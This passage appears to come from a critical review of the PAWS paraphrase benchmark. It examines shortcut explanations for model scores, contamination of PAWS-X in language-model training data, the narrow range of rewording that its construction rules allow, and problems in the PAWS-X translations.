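Zhang and colleagues conclude that PAWS "effectively measures sensitivity of models on word order and syntactic structure". Their best evidence is that adding information about context to DecAtt raised its accuracy on the Wikipedia part from 57.1% to 68.6%, and from 55.8% to 88.8% with the extra round of training. To do well on that part of PAWS, a model evidently needs more information than which words the sentences contain.

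This supports the claim about word order better than the claim about structure. A model could use word order without working out who did what to whom. It might, for instance, learn that a word which has moved a long way usually signals a change of meaning. DecAtt and the bag-of-words model would miss such clues too, so their failure doesn't show how the successful models used word order.

Gains on the Quora part may not even show that a model has learned to use word order. PAWS training raised DecAtt's AUC there from 26.3% to 51.1%, close to the BiLSTM's 52.3%. Yet DecAtt ignores word order, and most Quora pairs contain exactly the same words, so it has almost no way to detect the swap. It may have used an artefact instead, either by learning which words tend to occur in questions that keep their meaning after a swap, such as "difference" in a question about the difference between two things,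 or by picking up on the annotators' small corrections.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a DIIN model trained on one part of PAWS could classify pairs from the other. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Training data | Quora part | Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 28.2 | 44.2 |
| QQP only | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and Quora part | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and main Wikipedia part | 58.5 | 92.9 |
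| The same, with the swaps-only Wikipedia pairs | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| QQP and both main parts | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| All of the above | 89.9 | 93.8 |

Training on Quora questions clearly helped with Wikipedia sentences, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than the vocabulary of one website. But the same program had swapped the words in both parts, so the experiment tests transfer to new topics and a new style of writing, and provides little evidence about pairs made in another way. The method of construction seems to matter, because adding the swaps-only pairs raised the score on the Quora part, which consists entirely of swaps, by 12.1 points, but the score on the Wikipedia part by only 0.6. Some of that difference is expected, because the Wikipedia score had little room to rise.

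Zhang and colleagues give one example from outside PAWS. In the first sentence, an office worker with a drinking problem, not the sales manager, "hit the bottle." The second scrambles the first so that the office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle. BERT labeled the pair a paraphrase after training on QQP, but correctly rejected it after PAWS training. This single example doesn't show whether BERT would do as well on other pairs from outside PAWS.

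### Training on PAWS and the meaning of phrases

If PAWS teaches a model to use structure, the effect might also show up in how the model represents phrases. Yu and Ettinger (2021) looked for this effect in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, where composition means combining the meanings of words into the meaning of a phrase. They fine-tuned BERT and four related models on only the Quora part of PAWS, and the models scored between 80.1% and 91.2% on the 677 development pairs.

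The researchers then examined the models' vectors for two-word phrases. One test used 410 pairs of phrases with the words reversed, such as "law school" and "school law", and compared the similarity of their vectors with people's similarity ratings. PAWS training slightly weakened the correlation between the two for most of the models. Another test measured how well the vectors separated paraphrases from other phrases when every pair shared exactly half its words. Accuracy was barely above chance both before and after PAWS training.

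The reversed-phrase test can detect improvement. When Yu and Ettinger fine-tuned BERT on phrases labelled with positive or negative sentiment, its best correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.39. But the PAWS result applies only to short phrases. A model might learn to compare word order across two long sentences without changing how it represents "law school" on its own.

Yu and Ettinger suspected that the models had learned a shortcut based on how far the swapped words had moved. They measured this distance as the number of positions the first swapped word had shifted, divided by the length of the longer sentence. In "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", the first swapped word is "New", which moves two places in a six-word phrase, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. Among the 677 pairs, paraphrases tended to have shorter distances than non-paraphrases, and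 the models' answers followed the same pattern.

A simple classifier that received only this distance scored 71.34%, which Yu and Ettinger call "non-trivial and comparably good". It got three fewer pairs right than always answering "different" would, so its score is no evidence that the shortcut works. The pattern in the models' answers is weak evidence too, because a model that understood every sentence and so matched the true labels would show the same pattern. Distance doesn't separate the flights examples either, because the paraphrase "flights to Florida from New York" moves "from" by two places, which also gives 0.33. Distance may still help a model a little, but on this evidence it can't account for accuracy of around 90%.

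### A few counterexamples in the training data

QQP contains a few pairs like those in PAWS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 247 non-paraphrases whose two questions have the same bag of words, and tested how much a model learns from them.

Researchers first tried bigger models and more general training text. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on about ten times as much text, scored 42.6% on the Quora part of PAWS after fine-tuning on QQP, compared with 36.1% for BERT. Larger versions of both models scored about 40%. A BERT model trained only on QQP scored 40.6%, so general training gave no clear benefit.

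Training BERT on QQP together with three natural language inference datasets helped more, raising its accuracy on PAWS to 45.9%. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Tu and colleagues then removed 228 of the counterexamples, about 0.06% of QQP's training pairs, and accuracy fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. They conclude that pre-trained models generalise from rare examples in the training data and do not extrapolate to patterns absent from it.

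The experiment shows that a few hundred pairs can change a model's answers, but it is less clear that they teach the model to tell PAWS pairs apart. If a model answers "different" at random on a fraction q of the 677 pairs, its expected accuracy is 28.2 + 43.6q percent, which is 38.2% when q is 0.23 and 45.9% when q is 0.41. The counterexamples may only have made BERT more likely to answer "different" when two questions share all their words, and accuracy alone can't distinguish this from learning to tell the pairs apart.

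The same problem affects the result in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a simple bag-of-words model on QQP and collected the 71,116 pairs that it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Non-paraphrases in this group share more words than those in QQP as a whole. After fine-tuning BERT on all of QQP, they trained it further on only these pairs. Its accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8% without any PAWS training, while its accuracy on QQP fell by about two points. The gain on PAWS is large, but 48.8% is still 23 points below what a model would score by answering "not a paraphrase" every time.

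Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned models directly on PAWS, with results more favourable to the test. They compared PAWS with HANS, an adversarial test set for natural language inference built from a small number of templates. With about 12,000 training examples, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS, and grammatically more complex. Accuracy on PAWS fell as length and complexity increased. This would be expected if the models had to analyse the sentences, though a cruder method would also have more chances to go wrong on longer sentences. Tu and colleagues caution that test sets of this kind often cover only one specific type of change from ordinary data, so improvements on them may not carry over to other types.

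### Errors that a PAWS score does not reveal

A model can do well on PAWS and still make elementary mistakes. BERT reads the two sentences of a pair as a single sequence, so its answer can depend on which comes first. Chen and colleagues reversed the sentences in each pair and found that BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, changed its answer for 3.7% of QQP pairs and 2.7% of PAWS pairs. The order of two sentences doesn't affect whether they mean the same thing, so one of the two answers must be wrong. After training on PAWS as well, BERT still changed its answer for 4.0% of pairs in the combined data.

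Chen and colleagues also paired each sentence with itself. The model trained on QQP classified 2.4% of the identical pairs from QQP as different in meaning, and 7.4% of those from PAWS. When the training data included PAWS, the error rate on the combined data was 0.5%. Much of that improvement probably comes from the identical pairs that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately left in the training set. When Chen and colleagues added identical pairs to QQP, the error disappeared completely.

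An ordinary PAWS score doesn't reveal either fault, because the development and test sets contain no identical pairs and the standard test presents each pair in only one order. These faults matter in practice because a search engine has to rank many candidates by how well they match a query. In Chen and colleagues' ranking test, the model trained on QQP gave 43% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS a higher score than it gave a sentence paired with itself. It did the same for 42% of the real paraphrases, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups.

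### Implausible sentences as a clue

Swapped words have caused a different problem in tests of models that handle both pictures and text. In these tests, a model sees a picture and has to choose between the correct caption and one with some words changed or swapped. *SugarCrepe* (2023) reports that text-only models could spot the wrong caption without seeing the picture, because that caption was implausible. For example, "a ball chasing a dog" is less plausible than "a dog chasing a ball".

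The language-model filter and the fluency check give PAWS some protection against this. The task also differs, because one of the two captions is always wrong and a model only has to find the odd one. In a PAWS pair, both sentences can be natural, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", so a model has to compare them to find the difference.

The fluency check does not remove every clue, because annotators judged whether a sentence was grammatical and coherent, not whether it was true. One Wikipedia sentence in PAWS places the "Taunton Castle" in Rio de Janeiro on August 1 and in Penang on October 31, and its partner swaps the dates. Both read equally well, but a model that had learned the facts from Wikipedia could recognise one as false. A false sentence is a sign of a swap, and 88% of the Wikipedia swaps changed the meaning.

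Slight awkwardness could also reveal a swap, since the filter accepted sentences somewhat less probable than their sources. The back-translated sentences had no fluency check, so typical translation errors might indicate "same". Zhang and colleagues did not report how well a model could do from plausibility alone, which they could have tested simply by training a classifier on only the language-model scores of the two sentences.

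### Scores from 2025 and 2026

PAWS is still in wide use. Hugging Face counted 118,527 downloads in one month in mid-2026, although automated test runs may account for many of them. Some researchers still fine-tune models on the task before testing them, as in *BidirLM* (2026), which uses PAWS-X and reports F1. Researchers often test large language models zero-shot, with no training on the task and no examples in the prompt.

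Zero-shot scores for small models are modest. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) reports a best score of 68.9% in Spanish, from Mistral-7B. Mistral Small 3, with 24 billion parameters, did best in Catalan (70.6%) and Galician (67.8%). If the labels in these versions are split much as they are in the English Wikipedia part, always answering "different" would score about 55%.

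*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) reports even lower English scores for small open models. Qwen2 scored 63.3%, Gemma 61.7%, Qwen2.5 58.3% and Llama 3.2 55.9%, which is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The ranking doesn't follow general ability. Qwen2.5 scored much higher than Qwen2 on a set of difficult science questions (48.6% against 40.0%), but five points lower on PAWS.

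These results are not directly comparable with BERT's 90.4% in 2019, because BERT had trained on 49,401 PAWS pairs. A model trained on PAWS learns the annotators' standard for a paraphrase, whereas a zero-shot model has to infer it from the prompt. If the zero-shot model applies a looser standard, it will label many pairs as paraphrases that the annotators labelled as different. A low zero-shot score can therefore come from applying a different standard as well as from misreading the sentences.

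The scores of small models from early 2025 also don't indicate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, and developers don't routinely publish such results. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% gave no results on any multilingual dataset. The others mostly used the same few tests.

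### PAWS in training data

High scores from recent models would also be hard to interpret, because anyone can download the PAWS pairs and their labels. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which may include test data, a problem known as contamination. One public dataset on Hugging Face presents English PAWS-X pairs as prompts that ask whether one sentence is a paraphrase of the other, followed by the answer. A model trained on such prompts has already been trained on the task, even if the test pairs were not in its training data, so its score is not truly zero-shot.

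Several studies have looked for signs of contamination in PAWS-X. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 write three altered versions of each test item and then pick from four options that included the original. Both models chose the original far more often than chance, GPT-4 more so than PaLM 2.

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, instead used the order of the examples to test whether models had seen a dataset. A model that has never seen a dataset should find the published order about as probable as a shuffled one. If it finds the published order significantly more probable, it has probably seen the published file. Six of the seven models they tested, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2, gave this result for PAWS-X. The exception was Aya-23-8B. The method can detect that a dataset was in the training text, but not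 how much of it the model saw.

In the most recent tests, Uppadhyay and colleagues had a separate model write nine rewordings of each item, then checked whether seven newer models did better on the original. PAWS-X showed a significant gap for 67.9% of the combinations of model and language, the highest share among the nine datasets tested. For several newer datasets, the share was 2% or less. They also asked the models to pick out the original item from versions with some words replaced by synonyms. The models picked correctly for 32.6% of PAWS-X items on average and 47.6% of the English ones, compared with 20% by chance.

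Both methods depend on the quality of the reworded items, as Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, and the quiz figure is optimistic because it uses each model's best result across answer positions. The first method may suit PAWS-X especially poorly because the labels depend on exact wording. Rephrasing a pair can make it easier or harder, or even change the correct answer. The quiz is also weak on PAWS-X because many of the English sentences come directly from Wikipedia. A model might recognise a sentence because its training data included the article, even if that data did not include PAWS. The order test avoids this problem because the sentences do not appear in the same order on Wikipedia as in PAWS.

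The results make it likely that many models have seen PAWS-X. It is unclear how much this raises their scores, since a model can recognise a sentence without remembering its label. Ahuja and colleagues found signs of PAWS-X in Mistral-7B, yet a Mistral-7B model led the Spanish results with only 68.9%. A more direct check would be to swap words in sentences published after a model's training ended, have people label the new pairs, and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets.

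## How much phrasing PAWS covers

A PAWS score can reflect only the kinds of rewording that the dataset's pairs contain. The rules Zhang and colleagues used to build the pairs exclude some kinds completely and make others rare. Much of this follows from the rules alone, but other researchers have since measured how much the wording varies in the finished dataset.

### What the construction rules exclude

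Word swapping keeps a sentence's words and the order of its grammatical tags. It therefore cannot turn an active sentence into a passive one, which would add "was" and "by", or a verb into a noun, as when "decided" becomes "made a decision". It also cannot move a phrase to the front of a sentence, because that changes the order of the tags. One PAWS pair is "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". The two sentences use the same words, but only the second starts with a preposition, so only back-translation could have produced the pair.

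A swap preserves the meaning only in special cases. The swapped items may belong to a list or to a relation that works both ways (if A married B, then B married A), or two swaps may cancel out, as in the flights example. Because a filter removes reordered lists, mainly the other two cases remain. Nearly all the paraphrases in the Quora part are swaps of these kinds, because it has no back-translations.

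The source sentences are also restricted, because each needs two items that can be swapped. "It rained all night" has no such items. "The disaster saddened the girl" has two nouns, but the language model would probably score "The girl saddened the disaster" too low. Sentences that mention two people, two places or two dates are therefore more likely to appear in PAWS. Back-translation started from the sentences in swapped pairs, so the same restriction applies to its pairs.

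The main limit on how much back-translation can change a sentence's wording is the minimum cosine of 0.9 between the word counts of the two sentences. If a sentence has n different words and the translation replaces k of them one for one, the two sentences share n − k words and the cosine is (n − k)/n. This allows two replacements in a sentence of twenty words, one in a sentence of ten, and none in a sentence of nine. Repeated words relax the limit slightly because the cosine uses squared counts. If "the" occurs four times in a twenty-word sentence and the other sixteen words occur once each, the squares add up to 32, and replacing three of the sixteen still gives a cosine of 29/32, or 0.91.

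Adding words lowers the cosine less than replacing them does. If the new sentence keeps all n words and adds m others, the cosine is √(n/(n + m)), so a twenty-word sentence can gain four words and still pass, even though the added words may change its meaning.

For short sentences, the limit can exclude even a simple change to the passive. "The disaster saddened the girl" contains "the" twice and three other words once each, so its squared word counts add up to 4 + 3 = 7. "The girl was saddened by the disaster" adds "was" and "by", which raises the sum to 9. Multiplying the two sentences' counts for each word and adding the results gives 7, so the cosine is 7/(√7 × √9), or about 0.88, which is below the limit.

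Passives of longer sentences can pass the threshold. "The disaster saddened the young girl deeply" and its passive have a cosine of just over 0.90. If the verb changes form in the passive, as "wrote" does to "written", the active sentence needs about 19 different words to pass. The average sentence in the Wikipedia part is about that long, so the threshold would admit many passives if the translation system produced them.

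Some pairs with inferred labels vary more than the threshold suggests, because Zhang and colleagues compared each back-translation only with the sentence it came from. Suppose a sentence and its swapped version contain the same twenty distinct words. If the back-translation of one replaces two of those words and the back-translation of the other replaces two different ones, the back-translations share sixteen words and their cosine is 0.8.

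The rule that at least four of five judges must agree removes borderline paraphrases. Bhagat and Hovy describe 25 kinds of rewording, each of which relaxes strict equivalence in its own way. Their annotators accepted changes of tense 70% of the time and synonyms 95% of the time. If five judges each accepted pairs independently at those rates, the rule would discard 44% of the tense changes and about 2% of the synonym pairs. Real judgments are not independent, since some pairs are clearer than others, but the rule still tends to remove the rewordings that people dispute most.

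### Kinds of paraphrase that are missing or rare

Linguists have named the kinds of rewording that these rules leave out. The typology in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) lists 25 types of paraphrase, grouped mainly by whether the change starts with a word, the sentence structure or the meaning as a whole. It also lists 13 types of change that do not preserve meaning. The table applies the PAWS rules to six common kinds of rewording.

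| Kind of rewording | Example | Swapping | Back-translation with a cosine of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of order | "toured in 1953" moved to "In 1953 … toured" | rarely | yes |
| Synonym | "formed" / "founded" | no | about one word in ten |
| Active to passive | "saddened" / "was saddened by" | no | not in very short sentences |
| One word for several | "decided" / "made a decision" | no | only in sentences of about 19 words or more |
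| Negated opposite | "failed" / "did not pass" | no | only in sentences of about 19 words or more |
| Complete rewording | "Avoid procrastination" / "Stop postponing what you seek to do" | no | no |

The last example comes from Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*. The two sentences have no words in common, so their cosine is 0. In another of Wahle's pairs, "Do not postpone what you seek to do" becomes "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish", which keeps the structure and replaces only two words. The pair's cosine is 7/√(10 × 8), or 0.78, so it would fail as well.

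Wahle argues that a yes-or-no label hides which changes preserve meaning, and that models should learn to identify individual types of paraphrase. In Wahle's experiments, models trained on these types were better at finding duplicate Quora questions than models trained only on yes-or-no pairs. Because PAWS has only yes-or-no labels, a researcher who wants to know whether a model handles passives better than synonyms would first have to find and mark the relevant pairs, and there may be very few pairs for several types.

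### Word position and vocabulary

The rules show which kinds of change PAWS can contain, but not how often each occurs. *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases* (Liu and Soh, 2022) proposed two measures of variety that need no human annotation.

Lexical deviation (LD) measures differences in vocabulary. Let C be the number of different words that occur in both sentences, and A the number that occur in at least one of them:

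LD = 1 − C/A

The result is 0 if both sentences use the same vocabulary and 1 if they share no words. Capital letters don't matter, and different forms of a word, such as "meet" and "met", count as the same word.

Word position deviation (WPD) measures how far the words shared by two sentences have moved. Each word has a position from 0, for the first word in its sentence, to 1, for the last. WPD is the average distance between the shared words' positions in the two sentences. If a word occurs more than once, the program compares each occurrence with the nearest one in the other sentence and averages the distances. It does this from each sentence to the other and keeps the larger average.

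Liu and Soh illustrate their definitions with "Yesterday, Bob met Tom at the store" and "Tom met Bob yesterday while they were at the store". The table gives the word positions, ignoring punctuation.

| Shared word | First sentence | Second sentence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| yesterday | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bob | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| met | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Tom | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| at | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
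| the | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| store | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The WPD is the average distance, 0.18. The sentences share seven words, and the second adds three ("while", "they" and "were"), so LD is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

The same calculation for pairs discussed earlier shows what each measure responds to.

| Pair | WPD | LD |
|---|---|---|
| "flights from New York to Florida" / "flights to Florida from New York" | 0.40 | 0 |
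| "flights from New York to Florida" / "flights from Florida to New York" | 0.27 | 0 |
| "Erikson formed …" / "Erikson founded …" | 0 | 0.18 |
| "The disaster saddened the girl" / "The girl was saddened by the disaster" | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Neither measure accounts for meaning. The sentences in the first row describe flights in the same direction, but they have a higher WPD than those in the second row, which describe flights in opposite directions.

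Liu and Soh applied the measures to PAWS and to MRPC, which is taken from news reports. They found that changes of vocabulary were "almost absent" in PAWS and common in MRPC. Word movement, measured by WPD, was similar and fairly low in both, though somewhat greater in MRPC. PAWS has less movement, despite being about word order, partly because WPD averages over every shared word. A swap can therefore reverse the meaning of a long sentence but hardly change its WPD. For example, if two words ten places apart trade places in a sentence of 21 different words, each moves by 0.5 and the other 19 stay where they are, so WPD is only 1/21, or about 0.05.

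Liu and Soh acknowledge that their measures can't identify the type of change. In *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (2023), Wahle and two co-authors calculated both measures for examples of 26 paraphrase types and found that the scores for different types correlated strongly, at 0.89 on average. So although the low scores for PAWS show that its sentences change little, a dataset could score high without covering many types of paraphrase.

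### Overlap in PAWS and other collections

Several studies have measured vocabulary with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two sentences share divided by the number that occur in either. This equals 1 − LD, except that "meet" and "met" usually count as different words. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022), in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*, calculated it separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. They also included a collection of tweets that link to the same news article.

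The last column of the table expresses the paraphrases' overlap as the number of one-for-one word replacements that would produce it in a sentence of twenty different words.

| Dataset | Overlap in paraphrases | Overlap in non-paraphrases | Equivalent replacements per 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, Quora part | 95.2% | 96.8% | 0.5 |
| PAWS, Wikipedia part | 84.5% | 85.0% | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 56.0% | 42.6% | 5.6 |
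| Twitter | 29.3% | 7.7% | 10.9 |

By this measure, paraphrases in MRPC change about three times as many words as those in the Wikipedia part of PAWS, and paraphrases on Twitter change more than six times as many. The Quora part falls slightly short of 100%, probably because annotators corrected some of the swapped sentences.

While preparing data for a method of editing sentences, Li, Michail and colleagues (*Sentence Smith*, 2025) compared PAWS with paraphrases written by ChatGPT. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.90 for 1,738 PAWS paraphrases and 0.40 for 11,457 from ChatGPT. In a twenty-word sentence, that corresponds to replacing about one word for PAWS and nearly nine for ChatGPT. The PAWS figure is higher than the one in the table, possibly because they averaged only the pairs that had passed their filters. Their counts suggest this, since each is one more than the number of items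 in their final test set.

The PAWS and ChatGPT paraphrases came from different source sentences, so part of the gap could come from the sentences rather than from how people or programs reworded them. Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) give a better comparison in *ParaFusion*. They took source sentences from several datasets, including the Wikipedia part of PAWS, had ChatGPT write five varied paraphrases of each, and compared these with the original paraphrases of the same sentences.

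They measured differences in structure with tree edit distance. A parser represents each sentence as a tree of nested phrases, and the distance is the number of insertions, deletions and label changes needed to turn one tree into the other. For PAWS sentences, the average distance was 9.5 with the original paraphrases and 27.0 with ChatGPT's. A measure of difference in vocabulary roughly doubled, from 19% to 40%. Wikipedia sentences evidently allow much more rewording than PAWS contains.

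The original paraphrases in MRPC had an average distance of 18.7, about twice the PAWS figure. Those in QQP averaged 9.3, almost the same as PAWS, although Quora's questions are generally shorter and so have smaller trees. These distances are clearer evidence that PAWS covers a narrow range of structures than the WPD results, where PAWS and MRPC looked similar.

ChatGPT's greater variety reduces precision. In one of Jayawardena and Yapa's examples, the source sentence mentions the surprising works of the renowned intellectual Stoyan Mihaylovski. ChatGPT's version calls the works remarkable and omits the description of Mihaylovski. The two sentences do not entail each other, though many readers would accept them as paraphrases. Four human annotators nevertheless rated ChatGPT's paraphrases slightly closer in meaning to their sources than the datasets' original paraphrases, at 4.46 against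 4.36 on a five-point scale. Those averages cover all the datasets, so they don't show how PAWS alone compares.

### The limits of back-translation

The minimum cosine only partly explains the narrow structure of PAWS, because back-translation tends to keep the structure of the source even without such a filter. Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2023) found this in *ParaAMR* when they compared three large collections of back-translated English with paraphrases generated from graphs of meaning.

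In their method, a program turns a sentence into a graph that links concepts, such as "know" and "need", according to how they are related. One concept, usually the main verb, is the focus. The program makes a different concept the focus without changing the other relations, and a second program writes a sentence from the new graph. The second program tends to put the focus near the beginning, so the new sentence often has a different structure.

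Huang and colleagues compared collections of paraphrases of the same 193,869 source sentences and had people rate 300 paraphrases from each. A rating of 1 meant the two sentences were almost the same, 2 meant only some words differed, and 3 meant the sentences had very different structures or wording.

| Collection | Tree edit distance | Average human rating | Share rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaNMT (back-translation) | 13.9 | 1.78 | 16.7% |
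| ParaBank1 (back-translation with forced word changes) | 14.5 | 1.78 | 15.1% |
| ParaBank2 (back-translation selected for variety) | 17.4 | 1.80 | 14.2% |
| ParaAMR (meaning graphs) | 22.1 | 1.90 | 18.2% |

The back-translations mostly replaced words with synonyms, as when a question about paddling down a river became one about rowing down it. Meaning graphs had a large advantage when measured by tree distance, but only a small one in human ratings. Even with meaning graphs, fewer than one paraphrase in five seemed very different from its source.

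This evidence applies only indirectly to PAWS. The three collections used Czech, while PAWS used German, and the amount of reordering depends on the language. The tree distances in the two studies are also not comparable. For ParaNMT, Jayawardena and Yapa report 3.1 and Huang and colleagues report 13.9, so the choice of sentences and parser must have a large effect. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that lowering the minimum cosine would, by itself, have given PAWS a wide range of sentence structures.

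### Why PAWS keeps its wording similar

PAWS needs closely worded paraphrases, since otherwise shared words would predict the label. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in the Wikipedia part, where, by Peng and colleagues' figures, the overlap differs by only half a percentage point between paraphrases and non-paraphrases, compared with 13 points in MRPC. Within this limit, Zhang and colleagues tried to increase variety, for instance by accepting a cosine below 1. Jayawardena and Yapa criticise the lack of structural variety but still consider the Wikipedia paraphrases significantly better than those in the other datasets they used.

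MRPC's greater variety is also less useful than it appears. Liu and Soh found many pairs with high lexical deviation in which the two sentences gave different information. In one pair labelled as paraphrases, one sentence has a stock rising $2.11, or about 11 percent, to close at $21.51, and the other has shares in PG&E Corp. rising $1.63, or 8 percent, to $21.03. The pair contains nine names, dates and quantities, but only "Friday" and "the New York Stock Exchange" appear in both sentences.

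Liu and Soh found at least one mismatch of this kind in 3,016 of MRPC's 3,900 paraphrase pairs (77%). They required each sentence to entail the other. Dolan and Brockett's judges used a looser standard, by which not all of these pairs are mistakes. By Liu and Soh's definition, much of MRPC's variety in wording comes from differences in content.

They then made a corrected version of MRPC. Where the sentences in a pair differed only in a single quantity, such as a price, they copied the value from one to the other. This repaired 476 pairs, and they relabelled the pairs they could not repair as non-paraphrases. They report relabelling 2,064 pairs, although subtracting 476 from 3,016 leaves 2,540. They do not report the lexical deviation of the remaining paraphrases, which would have shown how much of the variety was genuine.

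To test the correction, Liu and Soh trained two sizes of DeBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, on each dataset and evaluated them on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. The table gives the median F1 from five runs.

| Training data | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| MRPC | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| Corrected MRPC | 50.8 | 55.2 |

Liu and Soh conclude that better labels helped the models to generalise, but the paper does not specify how it calculates F1, so it is unclear how much they helped. If F1 is calculated only for the answer "same", a program that labelled every pair a paraphrase would score 61.3, higher than any of the MRPC results. Some researchers instead average the F1 scores for "same" and "different". That program would then score 30.7, the average of 61.3 and 0, which is almost identical to DeBERTa-large's 30.8.

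The match suggests that Liu and Soh used the average, and that after training on MRPC the larger model called nearly every PAWS pair a paraphrase, as models trained on QQP did in 2019. If so, random guessing would score about 50, and a model could achieve most of the improvement from 30.8 to 55.2 by answering "different" more often. The corrected data would encourage this because it contains many more non-paraphrases.

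On either reading, a model trained on MRPC's more varied sentences learned little that helped with PAWS. The two datasets seem to test largely separate abilities. Liu and Soh did not train a model on PAWS and test it on MRPC, so their results don't show how well PAWS training prepares a model for varied wording.

### PAWS pairs as examples of human paraphrase

The limited wording also matters when researchers use PAWS as a source of ordinary paraphrases. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) is a benchmark for programs that try to distinguish human writing from AI-generated text, including text paraphrased to avoid detection. For its category of human text paraphrased by a person, it combines paraphrase pairs from MRPC, PAWS and a third collection, and treats the first sentence of each pair as the human original and the second as a human paraphrase.

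This is wrong for PAWS, where a program generated one or both sentences of each pair and people only checked or corrected them. Because the order within each pair is random, the sentence taken as the human original may be the generated one. In their appendix, Zha and colleagues themselves describe the paraphrases as products of "controlled word scrambling and substitution techniques".

A detector that correctly identifies a back-translated sentence as machine-generated would therefore lose points on this benchmark. The size of the effect depends on which part of PAWS the benchmark uses, and its description is inconsistent. It specifies the Quora part but also a subset called "labeled_final", which is the name of the main Wikipedia part in the public release. The Quora part has only about 3,960 paraphrase pairs, so it could supply at most a quarter of the benchmark's 16,233 human originals.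 The Wikipedia part has about 28,900 and could supply far more.

The error also makes the benchmark misleading about how people paraphrase. Judging from the PAWS pairs, people would seem to change only one or two words in twenty, far fewer than in the MRPC pairs in the same category.

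## PAWS in other languages: translating the pairs or rebuilding them

PAWS is in English, so making the same test in another language means translating the pairs or building new ones from sentences in that language. Translation is quicker, and each translated pair can keep the label of the English original. But PAWS depends on pairs whose wording is almost the same, and translation can lose that similarity because most sentences have several good translations.

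### How translators produced PAWS-X

Yang and colleagues chose translation for PAWS-X, which covers French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They gave three reasons. Translators don't need the tagger and name-finding program that word swapping relies on. They are also trained to preserve meaning. Finally, because every language gets the same pairs, researchers can test how well what a model learns in one language transfers to another, or even ask whether a German sentence paraphrases a Japanese one.

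Time and cost limited human translation to 4,000 of the 16,000 development and test pairs in the Wikipedia part of PAWS. Yang and colleagues split these evenly into new development and test sets. In-house professionals translated the pairs into their native languages. A second worker checked a sample, and Yang and colleagues checked ten pairs in each language. Excluding pairs the translators could not translate, PAWS-X has 11,815 development pairs and 11,844 test pairs across six languages, or 23,659 in total. (One passage in the paper gives 23,459, but the counts for each language add up to the higher number.) A machine translation service translated the 49,401 training pairs.

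Yang and colleagues copied the labels from the English pairs, so nobody checked whether the labels still fit the translations. They also showed translators each sentence without its partner, so that one sentence would not influence the translation of the other. A translator who saw both might exaggerate the difference between them or smooth it over. But translating the sentences separately means that the same English words can be translated differently in each.

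### What happens to a minimal pair in translation

The pair about Derek and the vampires, which swaps "defeat" and "become", shows the problem. The table lists the other differences in three of the published translations, with the cosine of the word counts.

| Language | Differences apart from the swap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| English | "attacker" / "assassin" | 0.92 |
| German | "Slovak" / "Slowake", "zum" / "einen" | 0.80 |
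| Spanish | "atacante vampiro" / "asesino de vampiros", "para" / "para poder" | 0.79 |
| French | "toutefois" / "cependant", "battre" / "vaincre", "attaquant" / "assassin" | 0.70 |

All three translations fall below the minimum of 0.9 that Zhang and colleagues set for back-translations. In French, the translators chose different words for "however" and "defeat" in the two sentences. In German, "attacker" and "assassin" both became "Vampirjäger" (vampire hunter), which removed one difference, but one sentence has "Slovak", which looks like a person's name, and the other has "Slowake", a nationality. The Korean sentences differ in tense.

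The extra differences don't make this pair's label wrong, because the pair is a non-paraphrase. But a model could use them to label the pair "different" without identifying who defeats whom.

For paraphrases, the extra differences make the test harder. In one English pair, the Shawnee Trails Council "was born" from the merger of the Four Rivers and Audubon councils in the first sentence and "was formed" from it in the second. The Chinese translation of the first sentence keeps all three names in English, while the translation of the second renders "Four Rivers" by its meaning and "Audubon" by its sound. To recognise the paraphrase, a model has to match the English names to the Chinese ones, which the original pair did not require.

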